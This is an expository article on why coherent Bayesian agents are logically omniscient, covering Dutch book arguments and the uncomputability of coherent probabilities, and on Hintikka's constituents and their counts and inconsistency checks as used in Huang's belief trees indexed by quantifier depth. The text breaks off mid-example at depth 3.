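# Logical omniscience in probabilistic agents and belief trees indexed by quantifier depth

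## Why a standard Bayesian agent knows every logical truth

A logically omniscient agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it believes. If its beliefs come in degrees, it is certain of every valid sentence and believes any two logically equivalent sentences equally. Bayesian theory, the standard account of rational degrees of belief, treats those degrees as probabilities and learning as conditioning on evidence. Any agent that fits the theory exactly is logically omniscient. No person or computer is logically omniscient. Mathematicians, for example, spend years on questions whose answers follow from axioms they accepted long ago.

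Jaakko Hintikka's 1953 dissertation gave a method for listing every kind of world that a logical language can describe up to a chosen level of detail, and he developed and applied the method in papers of the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the listed descriptions are impossible, and finding out which can take a lot of work. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) arranges the descriptions in a tree and spreads an agent's belief over them. It represents ignorance of logic as belief in impossible descriptions that the agent has not yet refuted. The construction responds to a difficulty in ordinary probability theory, which requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth.

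### Sentences, structures and quantifier depth

First-order logic deals with individuals, their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Take a language with a single relation symbol R, and picture R(x, y) as an arrow running from x to y. The formula R(x, y) has no truth value until someone settles what x and y stand for. A sentence is a formula in which a quantifier governs every variable, so that it is simply true or false of a given world. Two sentences will serve as examples:

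- U: (∃x)(∀y) R(x, y), "some individual has arrows running to every individual, itself included".
- V: (∀y)(∃x) R(x, y), "every individual has an arrow running into it".

A structure is one way the world could be, as far as the language can describe it. It consists of a collection of individuals, called the domain, and a specification of which arrows there are. In a structure with two individuals and an arrow from each to the other, V is true and U is false, because neither individual has an arrow to itself. The domain may be infinite, and Huang also allows it to be empty.

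A sentence is valid if it is true in every structure, consistent if it is true in at least one, and inconsistent if it is true in none. Two sentences are equivalent if they are true in exactly the same structures. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every structure where the first is true. U entails V because an individual with arrows to everything gives each individual the incoming arrow that V requires, so "if U then V" is valid. V does not entail U, because V is true and U is false in the two-individual structure. V is equivalent to "there is no individual without an incoming arrow".

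An inconsistent sentence can look consistent. One example is "some individual has arrows to exactly those individuals that have no arrow to themselves". Such an individual would have an arrow to itself if and only if it did not.

The quantifier depth of a sentence is the largest number of nested quantifiers in it. "Some individual has an arrow to itself" has depth 1, and U and V have depth 2. The sentence "whenever arrows run from x to y and from y to z, an arrow runs from x to z" has depth 3. Joining two sentences of depth 2 with "and" gives a sentence of depth 2, because the quantifiers of one are not nested inside those of the other. Depth is roughly the number of individuals a reader must hold in mind together to understand the sentence.

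A first-order sentence is valid, meaning true in every structure, exactly when the usual proof systems can derive it. A computer that works through all possible derivations will therefore eventually find a proof of any valid sentence, but if the sentence is not valid, the search may run forever. In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid. This is true even if the language has only one two-place relation, such as R. With only one-place predicates, such as "x is red", an algorithm does exist.

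### Probability as a measure on structures

Rudolf Carnap, who began the programme of assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, used names and one-place predicates but no quantifiers. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, moved to full first-order languages, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended his work in 1966. The idea is to distribute a total weight of 1 over the structures, counting two structures as one if they make the same sentences true. The probability of a sentence is the weight of the structures that satisfy it. With μ for the measure that gives the weights,

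P(φ) = μ({M : φ is true in M}).

An agent that takes only three structures seriously might distribute its weight like this:

| Structure | Weight | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| One individual, no arrow | 0.2 | false | false |
| Two individuals, an arrow each way | 0.5 | false | true |
| One individual with an arrow to itself | 0.3 | true | true |

Then P(U) = 0.3 and P(V) = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The sentence "if U then V" is true in all three rows, so it has probability 1.

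The definition can also use rules for sentences instead of structures. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) call an assignment coherent with respect to a theory if every theorem gets probability 1 and the probabilities of two sentences add whenever the theory proves that they exclude each other. A proof in *Logical Induction* (2016) lists a third condition, that whatever the theory refutes gets probability 0, and cites Gaifman for the result that such an assignment always comes from a measure on consistent worlds. The result follows from the compactness of first-order logic. If no structure satisfies every sentence in a sequence of ever stronger sentences, then some sentence in the sequence is inconsistent and has probability 0. This lets the additivity rule extend from finitely many sentences to infinite families of them. The rules and the measures therefore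 define the same assignments, and "coherent" covers both definitions.

Logical omniscience now follows in three lines. Write [φ] for the set of structures in which φ is true.

- If φ is valid, [φ] contains every structure, so P(φ) = 1.
- If φ and ψ are equivalent, [φ] and [ψ] are the same set, so P(φ) = P(ψ).
- If φ entails ψ, [φ] lies inside [ψ], so P(ψ) equals P(φ) plus the weight of whatever else [ψ] contains, and P(ψ) ≥ P(φ).

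The derivation does not depend on how long a proof is or whether anyone has found one. A valid sentence gets the same probability as "if U then V" even if its shortest proof would fill a library.

The same difficulty arose earlier in the logic of knowledge. In Hintikka's system, an agent knows a sentence when it is true in every scenario consistent with what the agent knows. The laws of logic hold in all these scenarios, so the agent knows them all. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago 2006) lists seven closure conditions that fall under logical omniscience, the strongest being that an agent knows whatever its knowledge entails. Some of the seven weaken when belief comes in degrees. For example, an agent that gives probability 0.9 to A and 0.9 to "if A then B" can give B a probability as low as 0.8. But the agent must still be certain of every valid sentence and believe equivalent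 sentences equally.

### The betting argument for coherence

The Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is the best-known argument that a rational agent must be coherent, even if that seems too much to ask. It assumes that an agent with degree of belief q in a sentence regards q dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and will buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of such bets on which the agent loses money whatever happens.

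The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of an agent that believes S to degree 0.51 and "not S" to degree 0.51. The agent pays $1.02 for a ticket on each sentence, but exactly one ticket pays a dollar, so it loses two cents. Logical ignorance exposes an agent to sure losses in the same way. If it believes the logical truth "if U then V" only to degree 0.9, it will sell for 90 cents a ticket on which it must later pay out a dollar. If it believes V to degree 0.8 and the equivalent sentence "there is no individual without an incoming arrow" to degree 0.6, it will buy a ticket on V for 80 cents and sell a ticket on the other sentence for 60 cents. The payouts cancel, so it loses 20 cents.

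Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets inflicts a sure loss on a coherent agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that this depends heavily on how the rules are worded. An agent that is certain only of truth-table tautologies can still face a sure loss, because "if b has F, then something has F" is valid but is not a truth-table tautology. To be fully protected against losses of this logical kind, an agent must be certain of every valid first-order sentence.

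The argument assumes perfect logic in what it counts as a "sure" loss. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops a 1967 insight of the philosopher Ian Hacking and traces the assumption to the set of worlds over which losses are counted. By de Finetti's theorem, for any such set W, an agent escapes sure loss over W exactly when its degrees of belief are a weighted average of the true-or-false assignments that the worlds in W provide. If W contains exactly the logically possible worlds, these averages are the coherent probabilities, and the agent must be logically omniscient to avoid sure loss. But W might also contain a world in which "if U then V" is false, because the agent has not yet seen that the sentence is valid. In that world the agent that sold the ticket keeps its 90 cents, so the loss is certain only to somebody who has already done the logic. A newer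 argument by James Joyce, which replaces money with the accuracy of beliefs, depends on the same choice of worlds, and so does the question whether bets could exploit an agent with a belief tree.

The narrow choice is hard to defend for a reasoner with limits. A bookmaker must know a complicated logical truth to profit from someone who doubts it, and no general procedure exists for choosing which sentences to bet on. The argument also creates an odd incentive. Someone who must post odds on a sentence that is either valid or inconsistent, with no idea which, can avoid certain loss only by naming 0 or 1. A middling figure would reflect the evidence better, but it guarantees a loss against an opponent who knows the answer. Pettigrew describes a student who has just learned truth tables and meets Peirce's law, "if ((if p then q) then p), then p". It seems sensible for the student to be unsure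 at first and to grow more confident with each of the four rows. Pettigrew keeps omniscience as a requirement on ideal agents with unlimited computation and storage, which is about as much as the betting argument supports.

### Why such an agent learns nothing from a proof

Conditioning is the Bayesian rule for learning: after learning T, the agent's new probability for a hypothesis H is P(H given T) = P(H and T) / P(T). Suppose that T is a theorem, so that P(T) = 1 and P(not T) = 0. Since P(H) = P(H and T) + P(H and not T), and the last term is 0, P(H and T) equals P(H). Therefore

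P(H given T) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

The probability of every hypothesis stays where it was.

For an arithmetical example, let N be a particular unfactored ten-thousand-digit number, and let T be the unproved claim that N has an odd number of prime factors. T is not a truth of pure logic, but if it is true, it follows from a few basic axioms of arithmetic, so "if these axioms, then T" is valid. A coherent agent that is certain of the axioms must give T probability 1 if T is true and 0 if it is false.

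Suppose an untested machine reports that T is true. Let H be the hypothesis that the machine works, with prior probability 1/2, and assume a broken machine answers at random. A human reasoner who gives T even odds learns nothing about the machine from the report, because the report was equally likely whether or not the machine works. If somebody then proves T, the reasoner learns that the machine answered correctly, and the probability of H rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. A coherent agent that is certain of arithmetic moves to 2/3 as soon as it receives the report, because it was already certain of T, and the later proof does not change its belief in H.

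The same is true of any calculation that finishes. Peano arithmetic, the usual system of axioms for the natural numbers, proves what every terminating program outputs, so an agent that is coherent with respect to it is certain of each output before anyone runs the program. Garrabrant and colleagues aptly compare such an agent to a reasoner who has already thought forever. The theory therefore offers little help to someone deciding whether a program is worth running.

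The problem also arises in empirical science. Astronomers had known about the anomalous motion of Mercury's orbit long before Albert Einstein showed that his field equations account for it. Discovering this logical connection could raise confidence in the equations, but the standard theory gives the connection probability 1 from the beginning. Daniel Garber used the case in 1983 to argue that Bayesians need some account of learning logical facts. Jago makes the corresponding point about pure mathematics, arguing that one can hardly maintain that mathematicians learned nothing from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

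### Coherence without computation, and computation without coherence

A machine can be coherent despite Church's theorem. For example, it can assign probability 1 to every sentence that is true in the structure with two individuals and an arrow each way, and 0 to every other sentence. This assignment is coherent because all the probability is on one structure. It is also easy to compute, since the machine can evaluate each quantifier by trying both individuals, and a sentence with d quantifiers requires at most 2^d combinations. Every valid sentence is true in this structure, so the machine is certain of it without having proved it.

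However, this agent gives probability 0 to the consistent sentence "some individual has an arrow to itself", and no evidence can raise that probability, because the numerator in the conditioning formula stays at 0. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, call it dogmatism to assign 0 to a consistent sentence. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, argue that every sentence that some structure satisfies should have positive probability, which they regard as crucial for learning from evidence.

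Spreading the weight over all finite structures helps up to a point. A machine can list these structures and give them weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It can compute the probability of any sentence to any precision by checking enough of the list, since the weight of the remainder shrinks towards zero. This assignment is coherent and computable, and it gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some finite structure. But some consistent sentences are true only in infinite structures, such as "there is at least one individual, no individual has an arrow to itself, arrows compose, and every individual has an incoming arrow", where "arrows compose" abbreviates the depth-3 sentence given earlier. The machine gives this sentence probability 0, because following the arrows backwards never repeats an individual and never ends.

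No ingenuity will close the gap. Suppose that P is coherent, gives positive probability to every consistent sentence, and is computable in the sense that an algorithm returns P(φ) to any precision one asks for. Then there is a way to decide whether an arbitrary sentence φ is valid:

1. Start a search through all derivations for a proof of φ.
2. At the same time compute P(not φ) to within 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and stop as soon as the estimate is larger than its margin of error. At that point P(not φ) is certainly above 0.
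3. If the search finds a proof, answer "valid". If the estimate stops the process, answer "not valid".

When φ is valid, the search finds a proof, and the estimate never exceeds its margin of error because P(not φ) = 0. When φ is not valid, "not φ" is true in some structure, so it is consistent and by assumption has positive probability. A precise enough estimate will then exceed its margin of error. The procedure therefore always halts with the right answer. Church proved that no such procedure exists, so no such P exists either.

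The argument uses only one consequence of coherence, that inconsistent sentences get probability 0. A machine that gives positive probability to every consistent sentence must therefore also give positive probability to some inconsistent ones. There must be infinitely many of these, because a programmer could set a finite number to 0 by hand, which would produce a machine that the argument rules out.

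An agent that is certain of Peano arithmetic cannot compute coherent probabilities, even if it is dogmatic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable assignment is coherent with respect to those axioms. If one existed, a machine could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and add each sentence or its negation to a growing list, always choosing an option that leaves the whole list with positive probability. At least one option always does. The finished list would be a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which no algorithm can produce, by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Mercier and colleagues also construct coherent assignments that an algorithm approaches in the limit, but at no stage does anyone know how far off the current estimate is. They conclude that a logically omniscient probability function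 on arithmetic is "not only unrealistic, it cannot even be computed by a Turing machine".

### What a remedy must do

An agent that has to do its own reasoning must give up some coherence, and it is easy to give up too much. Pettigrew considers someone with degrees of belief in three sentences, A, B and C, who has not noticed that C is "A or B". If all eight combinations of true and false count as possible, any degrees of belief in the three sentences are allowed, and the person may be 90% sure of A and 10% sure of "A or B".

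Requiring coherence only in the long run does not solve this problem. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns arbitrary probabilities to a claim until it finds a proof or refutation, then moves to 1 or 0. Its beliefs are correct once a question is settled but worthless before then. They also ask that, if a program has a single output, a reasoner's probabilities for "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" come to add up to at most 1 before it is feasible to run the program.

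A remedy that requires too much of the agent brings back the original problem. Huang's agent is supposed to learn how to prove things, but if it had to give logically equivalent sentences equal probability, it would need a theorem prover before it could have any beliefs. Any remedy must therefore let the agent have positive belief in inconsistent sentences it has not yet refuted. It must also make the agent respect the logical connections it can check with its available means, and let a new refutation change its beliefs about everything connected with that refutation.

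## Listing the possible kinds of world at each quantifier depth

Huang's agent divides its belief among descriptions of worlds rather than the worlds themselves. The descriptions at each level of detail must form a finite list, every world must fit exactly one description on the list, and every sentence must correspond to a subset of the list. Huang uses Hintikka's 1965 definitions, which meet these conditions.

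### From truth tables to kinds of individual

Propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, is a simple case. Two basic sentences A and B allow four complete descriptions: both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is true. The sentence "A or B" is equivalent to the disjunction of the first three. Logicians call such a disjunction the sentence's disjunctive normal form. *Formulas of first-order logic in distributive normal form* (Nelte, 1997) describes Hintikka's normal forms as a generalisation of this form to first-order logic.

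Carnap's state descriptions are the obvious way to generalise, but they are infinitely long in an infinite domain because they name every individual and settle every basic fact about each one. With two individuals, a and b, the sentence V from earlier ("every individual has an arrow running into it") becomes "an arrow runs to a from a or from b, and an arrow runs to b from a or from b". In an infinite domain, this translation is also infinitely long.

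Hintikka listed kinds of individual instead. V, for example, means that no individual of the kind without an incoming arrow exists. Huang introduces the method with the same sentence, reading R as "is less than". A world may contain infinitely many individuals, but if a description relates each individual to only a few others, it can distinguish only finitely many kinds. A description of the whole world can then record whether each kind exists. The quantifier depth fixes how many individuals a description may relate to one another.

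The language must have finitely many predicates. Huang also leaves out names and function symbols, which is a minor restriction. A predicate "is c" can replace the name c, with an added axiom that something satisfies it. In a language with equality, predicates can also replace function symbols.

### The definitions

Suppose that someone has already picked individuals x₁ to xₖ₋₁ and now picks another, xₖ. An atomic formula is a predicate applied to variables, such as R(x₁, x₂). Let B₁, …, Bₘ be all the atomic formulas that mention xₖ and, apart from it, only the earlier individuals. A kind of individual of depth 0 is a formula

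γ⁰(x₁, …, xₖ) = ±B₁ ∧ ±B₂ ∧ … ∧ ±Bₘ,

where ∧ means "and", and each ± is a choice between a formula and its negation. In words, it describes how xₖ relates to itself and to each earlier individual. It leaves out the relations among the earlier individuals, because their own descriptions have already settled those.

A kind of individual of greater depth d adds information about what else exists. Let γ₁, …, γₙ be all the kinds of depth d − 1 for one further individual xₖ₊₁, described relative to x₁, …, xₖ. Then

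γᵈ(x₁, …, xₖ) = γ⁰(x₁, …, xₖ) ∧ ±(∃xₖ₊₁)γ₁ ∧ … ∧ ±(∃xₖ₊₁)γₙ.

A kind of individual, which Hintikka calls an "attributive constituent", specifies how xₖ relates to itself and the earlier individuals, and whether there is a further individual of each slightly less detailed kind.

A constituent of depth d applies the same idea to the world as a whole, before anyone has picked an individual. If γ₁, …, γₙ are now all the kinds of depth d − 1 for a single individual x₁, a constituent is a sentence

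δᵈ = ±(∃x₁)γ₁(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ±(∃x₁)γₙ(x₁).

A constituent lists every kind of individual and marks each "exists" or "does not exist". Equivalently, it can list only the kinds marked "exists", stating that there are individuals of each and that every individual belongs to one of them. At depth 0 there is nothing to describe, so Huang takes a trivially true sentence as the only constituent.

The formulas are long, but their structure is simple. Scott (1979), in *A note on distributive normal forms*, restates constituents without a formal language, as sets nested to a fixed number of levels. One can picture a constituent as the set of kinds that exist, and each kind as some basic facts together with a less deeply nested set of the same sort. Scott concedes that these sets translate back into logic so quickly that the restatement gains little, but suggests it may help readers see what the normal forms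 express.

### A language with one predicate

The smallest useful example has a single one-place predicate P, which can stand for "is red". The language has no equality sign, and the domain may be empty.

At depth 1, a constituent lists kinds of depth 0. The only atomic formula about x is P(x), so there are two kinds, red and not red. Each either exists or does not, which gives 2² = 4 constituents:

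- There are red individuals and individuals that are not red.
- There are red individuals and no others.
- There are individuals, and none of them is red.
- There are no individuals.

At depth 2, a constituent lists kinds of depth 1. Such a kind settles whether x is red, whether there is a red y, and whether there is a y that is not red. These three choices give 2 × 2² = 8 kinds:

| Kind | x is red | There is a red y | There is a y that is not red | Some y matches x |
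|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

The first three columns define each kind. The last follows from them and shows whether the kind includes a y of the same colour as x. A depth-2 constituent specifies which of the eight kinds exist, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such constituents.

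Now take the depth-2 sentence

W: (∀x)(∃y)(P(x) ↔ P(y)), "for every x there is a y with P(x) if and only if P(y)".

W requires every individual to have a match, so it excludes kinds 3, 4, 6 and 8. Kinds 1, 2, 5 and 7 may each exist or not, so 2⁴ = 16 constituents agree with W. These are the constituents with "does not exist" against kinds 3, 4, 6 and 8, and W is equivalent to their disjunction.

Some of the 16 constituents are impossible. In one, only kinds 1 and 7 exist, but an individual of kind 1 is red, and an individual of kind 7 can exist only if nothing is red. The definitions still include such constituents because they allow every combination of signs.

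The example has no equality sign, so x itself can make "there is a y" true. No individual can therefore be of kind 3, a red individual in a world without red things. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) includes equality and builds the descriptions from a quantifier that means "there is a y different from every individual mentioned so far". Kind 3 then describes the only red individual among others that are not red. There are still eight kinds, but W now excludes none of them, because x always matches itself. W's normal form therefore grows from 16 constituents to all 256.

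### Why every world and every sentence has a place

In any structure, each statement of the form "there is an individual of kind γ" is either true or false. So at each depth, exactly one pattern of signs matches the structure, and exactly one constituent is true in it. The constituents of a given depth are therefore mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive. By the same reasoning, every individual belongs to exactly one kind at each depth.

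Every sentence of depth d is equivalent to a disjunction of constituents of depth d, its distributive normal form. A procedure that works outwards from the innermost part of the sentence proves this. The first step is to rewrite the sentence using only "not", "or" and "there is". At each later stage, the procedure replaces a part of the sentence with a list of complete descriptions of the individuals that the part mentions:

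1. For a part without quantifiers, list the combinations of basic facts that make it true, as in a truth table.
2. For "φ or ψ", combine the two lists.
3. For "not φ", take all the descriptions of that depth that are missing from φ's list.
4. For "there is an x such that φ", take every description of the next depth that marks as existing at least one of the kinds of x on φ's list. Any facts in φ's list that do not involve x stay outside the quantifier.

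The last step works because "there is" distributes over "or": something is red or round exactly when something is red or something is round.

For example, W in the rewritten form is "there is no x such that there is no y that matches x". Four combinations of facts about x and y are possible, and "x matches y" holds in two of them. "There is a y that matches x" has the list 1, 2, 5, 7, and its negation has the list 3, 4, 6, 8. "There is an x without a match" then selects every constituent that marks at least one of kinds 3, 4, 6 and 8 as existing, which is 256 − 16 = 240 constituents. The outermost "not" leaves the other 16.

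If the two halves of an "or" have different depths, the procedure must first bring the shallower half to the greater depth. It does this by replacing each constituent with its refinements, which are deeper constituents that describe the same kind of world in more detail. To find the depth-1 constituent that a depth-2 constituent refines, delete everything about y from the kinds it marks as existing. Kinds 1 to 4 then shrink to "red", and kinds 5 to 8 shrink to "not red". The 256 constituents divide up as follows:

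| Depth-1 constituent | Condition on the depth-2 constituent | Refinements |
|---|---|---|
| Red individuals and others | at least one of kinds 1–4 and one of 5–8 | 15 × 15 = 225 |
| Red individuals only | at least one of kinds 1–4, none of 5–8 | 15 |
| No red individuals, but some others | none of kinds 1–4, at least one of 5–8 | 15 |
| No individuals | none of the eight | 1 |

The number 15 is 2⁴ − 1 because each selection must include at least one kind, which rules out only the empty selection. Each constituent is equivalent to the disjunction of its refinements. For example, kinds 1 to 4 cover every combination of answers to the two questions about y, so a red individual exists exactly when an individual of one of these four kinds exists. The same argument works at every depth.

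Deleting a constituent's innermost layer gives exactly one shallower constituent. The looser definition in *On Learning to Prove* allows two different constituents to share a refinement. Huang proves that any shared refinement is inconsistent, because a world that fit it would also have to fit two mutually exclusive constituents.

Two structures that fit the same constituent of depth d agree on every sentence of depth d or less, because that constituent is either in the sentence's normal form or not. Very different worlds can fit the same constituent. For example, one structure might have two individuals with an arrow each way between them, and another might have infinitely many such pairs, with no arrows between pairs. In both structures, no individual has an arrow to itself. For every individual x, some y has arrows to and from x, and some y (such as x itself) has no arrow to or from x.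 There are no other possibilities for y. All the individuals in both structures are therefore of a single kind, and the same depth-2 constituent describes both worlds.

A sentence of depth 3 distinguishes them. The sentence "there are x, y and z with an arrow from x to z but none from x to y and none from y to z" is true when there are many pairs, because y can come from a different pair, but false when there is only one. As the depth increases, each structure satisfies a sequence of increasingly detailed constituents, and the sequences for two structures first differ at the depth where some sentence first distinguishes them.

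### How many constituents there are

The definitions give the counts directly, as Huang shows in the later paper. Let aₖ be the number of atomic formulas that mention xₖ and otherwise only earlier individuals. Write K(d, k) for the number of kinds of depth d for the k-th individual, and C(d) for the number of constituents of depth d. Each atomic formula and each existence statement doubles the number of possibilities, so

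- K(0, k) = 2^(aₖ),
- K(d, k) = 2^(aₖ) × 2^K(d−1, k+1) for d of at least 1,
- C(d) = 2^K(d−1, 1) for d of at least 1.

With the single predicate P, aₖ is always 1. At depth 1 there are K(0, 1) = 2 kinds and C(1) = 2² = 4 constituents. At depth 2 there are K(1, 1) = 2 × 2² = 8 kinds and C(2) = 2⁸ = 256 constituents. At depth 3 there are K(2, 1) = 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds and C(3) = 2^512 constituents.

With a single two-place relation R, each new individual adds more atomic formulas than the one before. The first individual, x₁, adds only R(x₁, x₁). The second, x₂, adds R(x₁, x₂), R(x₂, x₁) and R(x₂, x₂). The third, x₃, adds five, with two relating it to x₁, two relating it to x₂, and R(x₃, x₃). So a₁ = 1, a₂ = 3 and a₃ = 5.

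- **Depth 1.** There are K(0, 1) = 2¹ = 2 kinds, with or without an arrow to itself. This gives C(1) = 2² = 4 constituents.
- **Depth 2.** A second individual can relate to the first in K(0, 2) = 2³ = 8 ways. Each kind of first individual settles its own arrow and which of these eight exist, so K(1, 1) = 2 × 2⁸ = 512 and C(2) = 2^512.
- **Depth 3.** A third individual can relate to the first two in K(0, 3) = 2⁵ = 32 ways. There are then K(1, 2) = 2³ × 2³² = 2^35 kinds of second individual, and K(2, 1) = 2 × 2^(2^35) = 2^(2^35 + 1) kinds of first individual. The number of constituents is C(3) = 2^(2^(2^35 + 1)).

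At depth 2, there are 512 kinds and 2^512 constituents, a number with 155 digits. At depth 3, the number of kinds has more than ten billion digits, and the number of constituents is 2 raised to the number of kinds, so no computer could store the full list. Huang's 2019 paper gives the correct number of constituents for depth 2, but its displayed formula numbers the kinds up to 2^512 instead of 512.

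The number of constituents in a sentence's normal form is a poor guide to how easily the sentence can be true. V fails for an individual x₁ if none of the existing kinds of x₂ has an arrow to x₁. Four of the eight kinds of x₂ have an arrow to x₁, so a kind of x₁ that violates V can include any selection of the other four. x₁ may or may not have an arrow to itself, so V excludes 2 × 2⁴ = 32 kinds of x₁. V's normal form contains the 2^480 constituents that mark all 32 as absent, which is about one in every 4.3 billion constituents at this depth.

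The sentence U, "some individual has arrows running to every individual", requires a kind of x₁ in which x₁ has an arrow to every existing kind of x₂. There are again 32 such kinds, but now only at least one of them has to exist. The normal form of U therefore contains 2^512 − 2^480 constituents, all but about one in 4.3 billion of the total. Yet U entails V, and the two counts are compatible only because almost all the constituents in U's normal form are impossible. Nelte shows more generally that the vast majority of constituents are inconsistent.

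### Why the conversion rule must be fixed

An inconsistent constituent is false in every structure, so adding it to a disjunction or removing it does not change where the disjunction is true. A sentence therefore usually has many distributive normal forms of the same depth, all equivalent to it. In the one-predicate language, 252 of the 256 depth-2 constituents are inconsistent. A depth-2 normal form of W must contain the other four, because W is valid (y can be x itself), but it can contain any selection of the 252, so W has 2^252 different normal forms at this depth.

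An agent that gives weight to some inconsistent constituents gets different degrees of belief in W from different normal forms, so it needs a single rule for converting sentences to normal form. The choice of normal form would not matter if the agent gave inconsistent constituents no weight.

One option is to keep only the consistent constituents, which gives each sentence a single normal form at a given depth. A sentence is valid exactly when this normal form contains every consistent constituent of that depth. An algorithm that computed the normal form of every sentence could therefore decide whether any sentence is valid by comparing its normal form with that of an obviously valid sentence. Church proved that no algorithm can decide validity for every sentence, so no algorithm can compute all the normal forms.

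The opposite option is to include every constituent that implies the sentence, which is how Huang informally explains the idea. An inconsistent constituent implies every sentence, so all 252 inconsistent constituents would appear in the normal forms of both W and "not W". No algorithm can apply this rule to every sentence. Both options also give equivalent sentences of the same depth the same list of constituents, and therefore the same degree of belief.

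Huang's formal definition requires only that some function assign a normal form to each sentence. The procedure that works outwards from the innermost part of a sentence is a suitable choice, because it follows the wording and doesn't require knowing which constituents are consistent. It gives W 16 constituents. It gives "W or not W" all 256, by combining W's 16 with the remaining 240. Both sentences are valid, but an agent that uses this procedure can be certain of "W or not W" and still doubt W.

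## Inconsistent descriptions and how greater depth exposes them

Most of the constituents on Hintikka's lists are impossible, including 252 of the 256 depth-2 constituents in the one-predicate language. A depth-2 constituent describes which colours exist through the outer quantifier, "there is an x", and again for each x through the inner quantifier, "there is a y". Both quantifiers range over the whole domain, so a constituent is impossible if these descriptions disagree, as they do in all 252 cases.

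The eight kinds of individual form four pairs, according to the colours that x finds among the y:

| Colours among the y | Kinds with red x | Kinds with x not red | Kinds that must exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and not red | 1 | 5 | 1 and 5 |
| Red only | 2 | 6 | 2 only |
| Not red only | 3 | 7 | 7 only |
| None | 4 | 8 | none |

Every x belongs to the same domain, so all the kinds that exist must come from the same row. The colours of the x must also match the colours in that row. In the top row, for example, there must be both a red x and an x that is not red, so kinds 1 and 5 must both exist. In the bottom row there is no y, so there can be no x either. Each row therefore allows exactly one constituent, so there are four in total. Each of the four depth-1 constituents has exactly one consistent refinement, even the one with 225 refinements.

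If the empty domain were excluded, only three constituents would be consistent. With an equality sign, depth-2 sentences can distinguish between zero, one and at least two individuals of each colour, so 3 × 3 = 9 of the 256 constituents are consistent.

### The check for trivial inconsistency

Hintikka turned this comparison into a mechanical check that works for any constituent. In Nelte's formulation, the check has three steps:

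1. Find every point where the constituent has described individuals x₁ to xₖ and lists the kinds that exist for the next individual, xₖ₊₁. Each earlier individual xᵢ must reappear on this list. To test this, put xᵢ in place of xₖ₊₁ in each listed kind. At least one kind must then be free of direct contradiction, both within itself and with the description of xₖ. A direct contradiction is a formula that appears together with its own negation.
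2. Delete one quantified variable from the constituent, along with every atomic formula that mentions it, and remove any repetitions. Do this separately for each quantified variable. Every deletion must leave the same constituent, one level shallower.
3. Apply the deletion test to every kind of individual inside the constituent as well.

A constituent that fails any step is trivially inconsistent. The check always finishes because a constituent is a finite formula. The reappearance test works because x₁ is still in the domain when the next quantifier introduces x₂. The deletion test works because every quantifier ranges over the same domain.

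In the one-predicate language, the deletion test alone rejects all 252 impossible constituents. For example, the constituent in which only kind 1 exists fails because deleting y leaves "there are red individuals and no others", while deleting x leaves "there are red individuals and others".

The reappearance test matters more in the language with the arrow relation R. At depth 2, each kind of x₁ lists which of the eight kinds of x₂ exist, and one of the x₂ is x₁ itself. If x₁ has an arrow to itself, the list must include an x₂ with arrows to x₁, from x₁ and to itself. If x₁ has no such arrow, the list must include an x₂ with none of the three. Half of all lists include the required kind, so 256 of the 512 kinds of x₁ fail the test. Nelte shows that the other 256 are all possible.

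### How many constituents are impossible

A consistent constituent must mark every impossible kind as absent, so if n kinds are impossible, at most 1/2ⁿ of the constituents can be consistent. In the one-predicate language, the four kinds without a match are impossible, which leaves the 16 constituents in W's normal form. Comparing the colours eliminates 12 of those.

With the relation R, 256 kinds are impossible, so at most 2^256 of the 2^512 depth-2 constituents are consistent, or fewer than one in 10^77. Nelte proves that the inconsistent fraction is at least 1 − 1/2^256 at every depth from 2 upwards, in any language without equality that has at least one predicate with two or more places. This bound does not cover the one-predicate language, whose only predicate has one place, and its inconsistent fraction at depth 2 is lower, at 63/64. At depth 1, every constituent is consistent if the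 language has no names.

Some other published definitions produce larger constituents and a greater number of inconsistent ones. Nelte uses the definition that gives the fewest constituents, so the bound does not come from needless repetition in the formulas. Nelte counts only constituents that contain a kind rejected by the reappearance test. An agent could dismiss all of these without looking at greater depth.

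### A contradiction that the check misses at depth 2

Some contradictions pass the check. Consider a depth-2 constituent in which only one kind of individual exists, with these features:

- x₁ has no arrow to itself.
- Some x₂ has no arrow to or from x₁, and none to itself.
- Some x₂ has an arrow from x₁ but none back to x₁, and none to itself.
- There are no other possibilities for x₂.

In such a world, every individual has an outgoing arrow and none has an incoming arrow. This is impossible, because every arrow must end at some individual. But the constituent passes both tests. x₁ can reappear as the x₂ with no arrows. Deleting either x₁ or x₂ leaves the same sentence, "there are individuals, and none has an arrow to itself", because either deletion removes all information about arrows between x₁ and x₂.

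At depth 3, the check rejects every refinement of this constituent:

1. Take an x₂ with an arrow from x₁. The refinement must list the kinds of x₃ that exist relative to these two.
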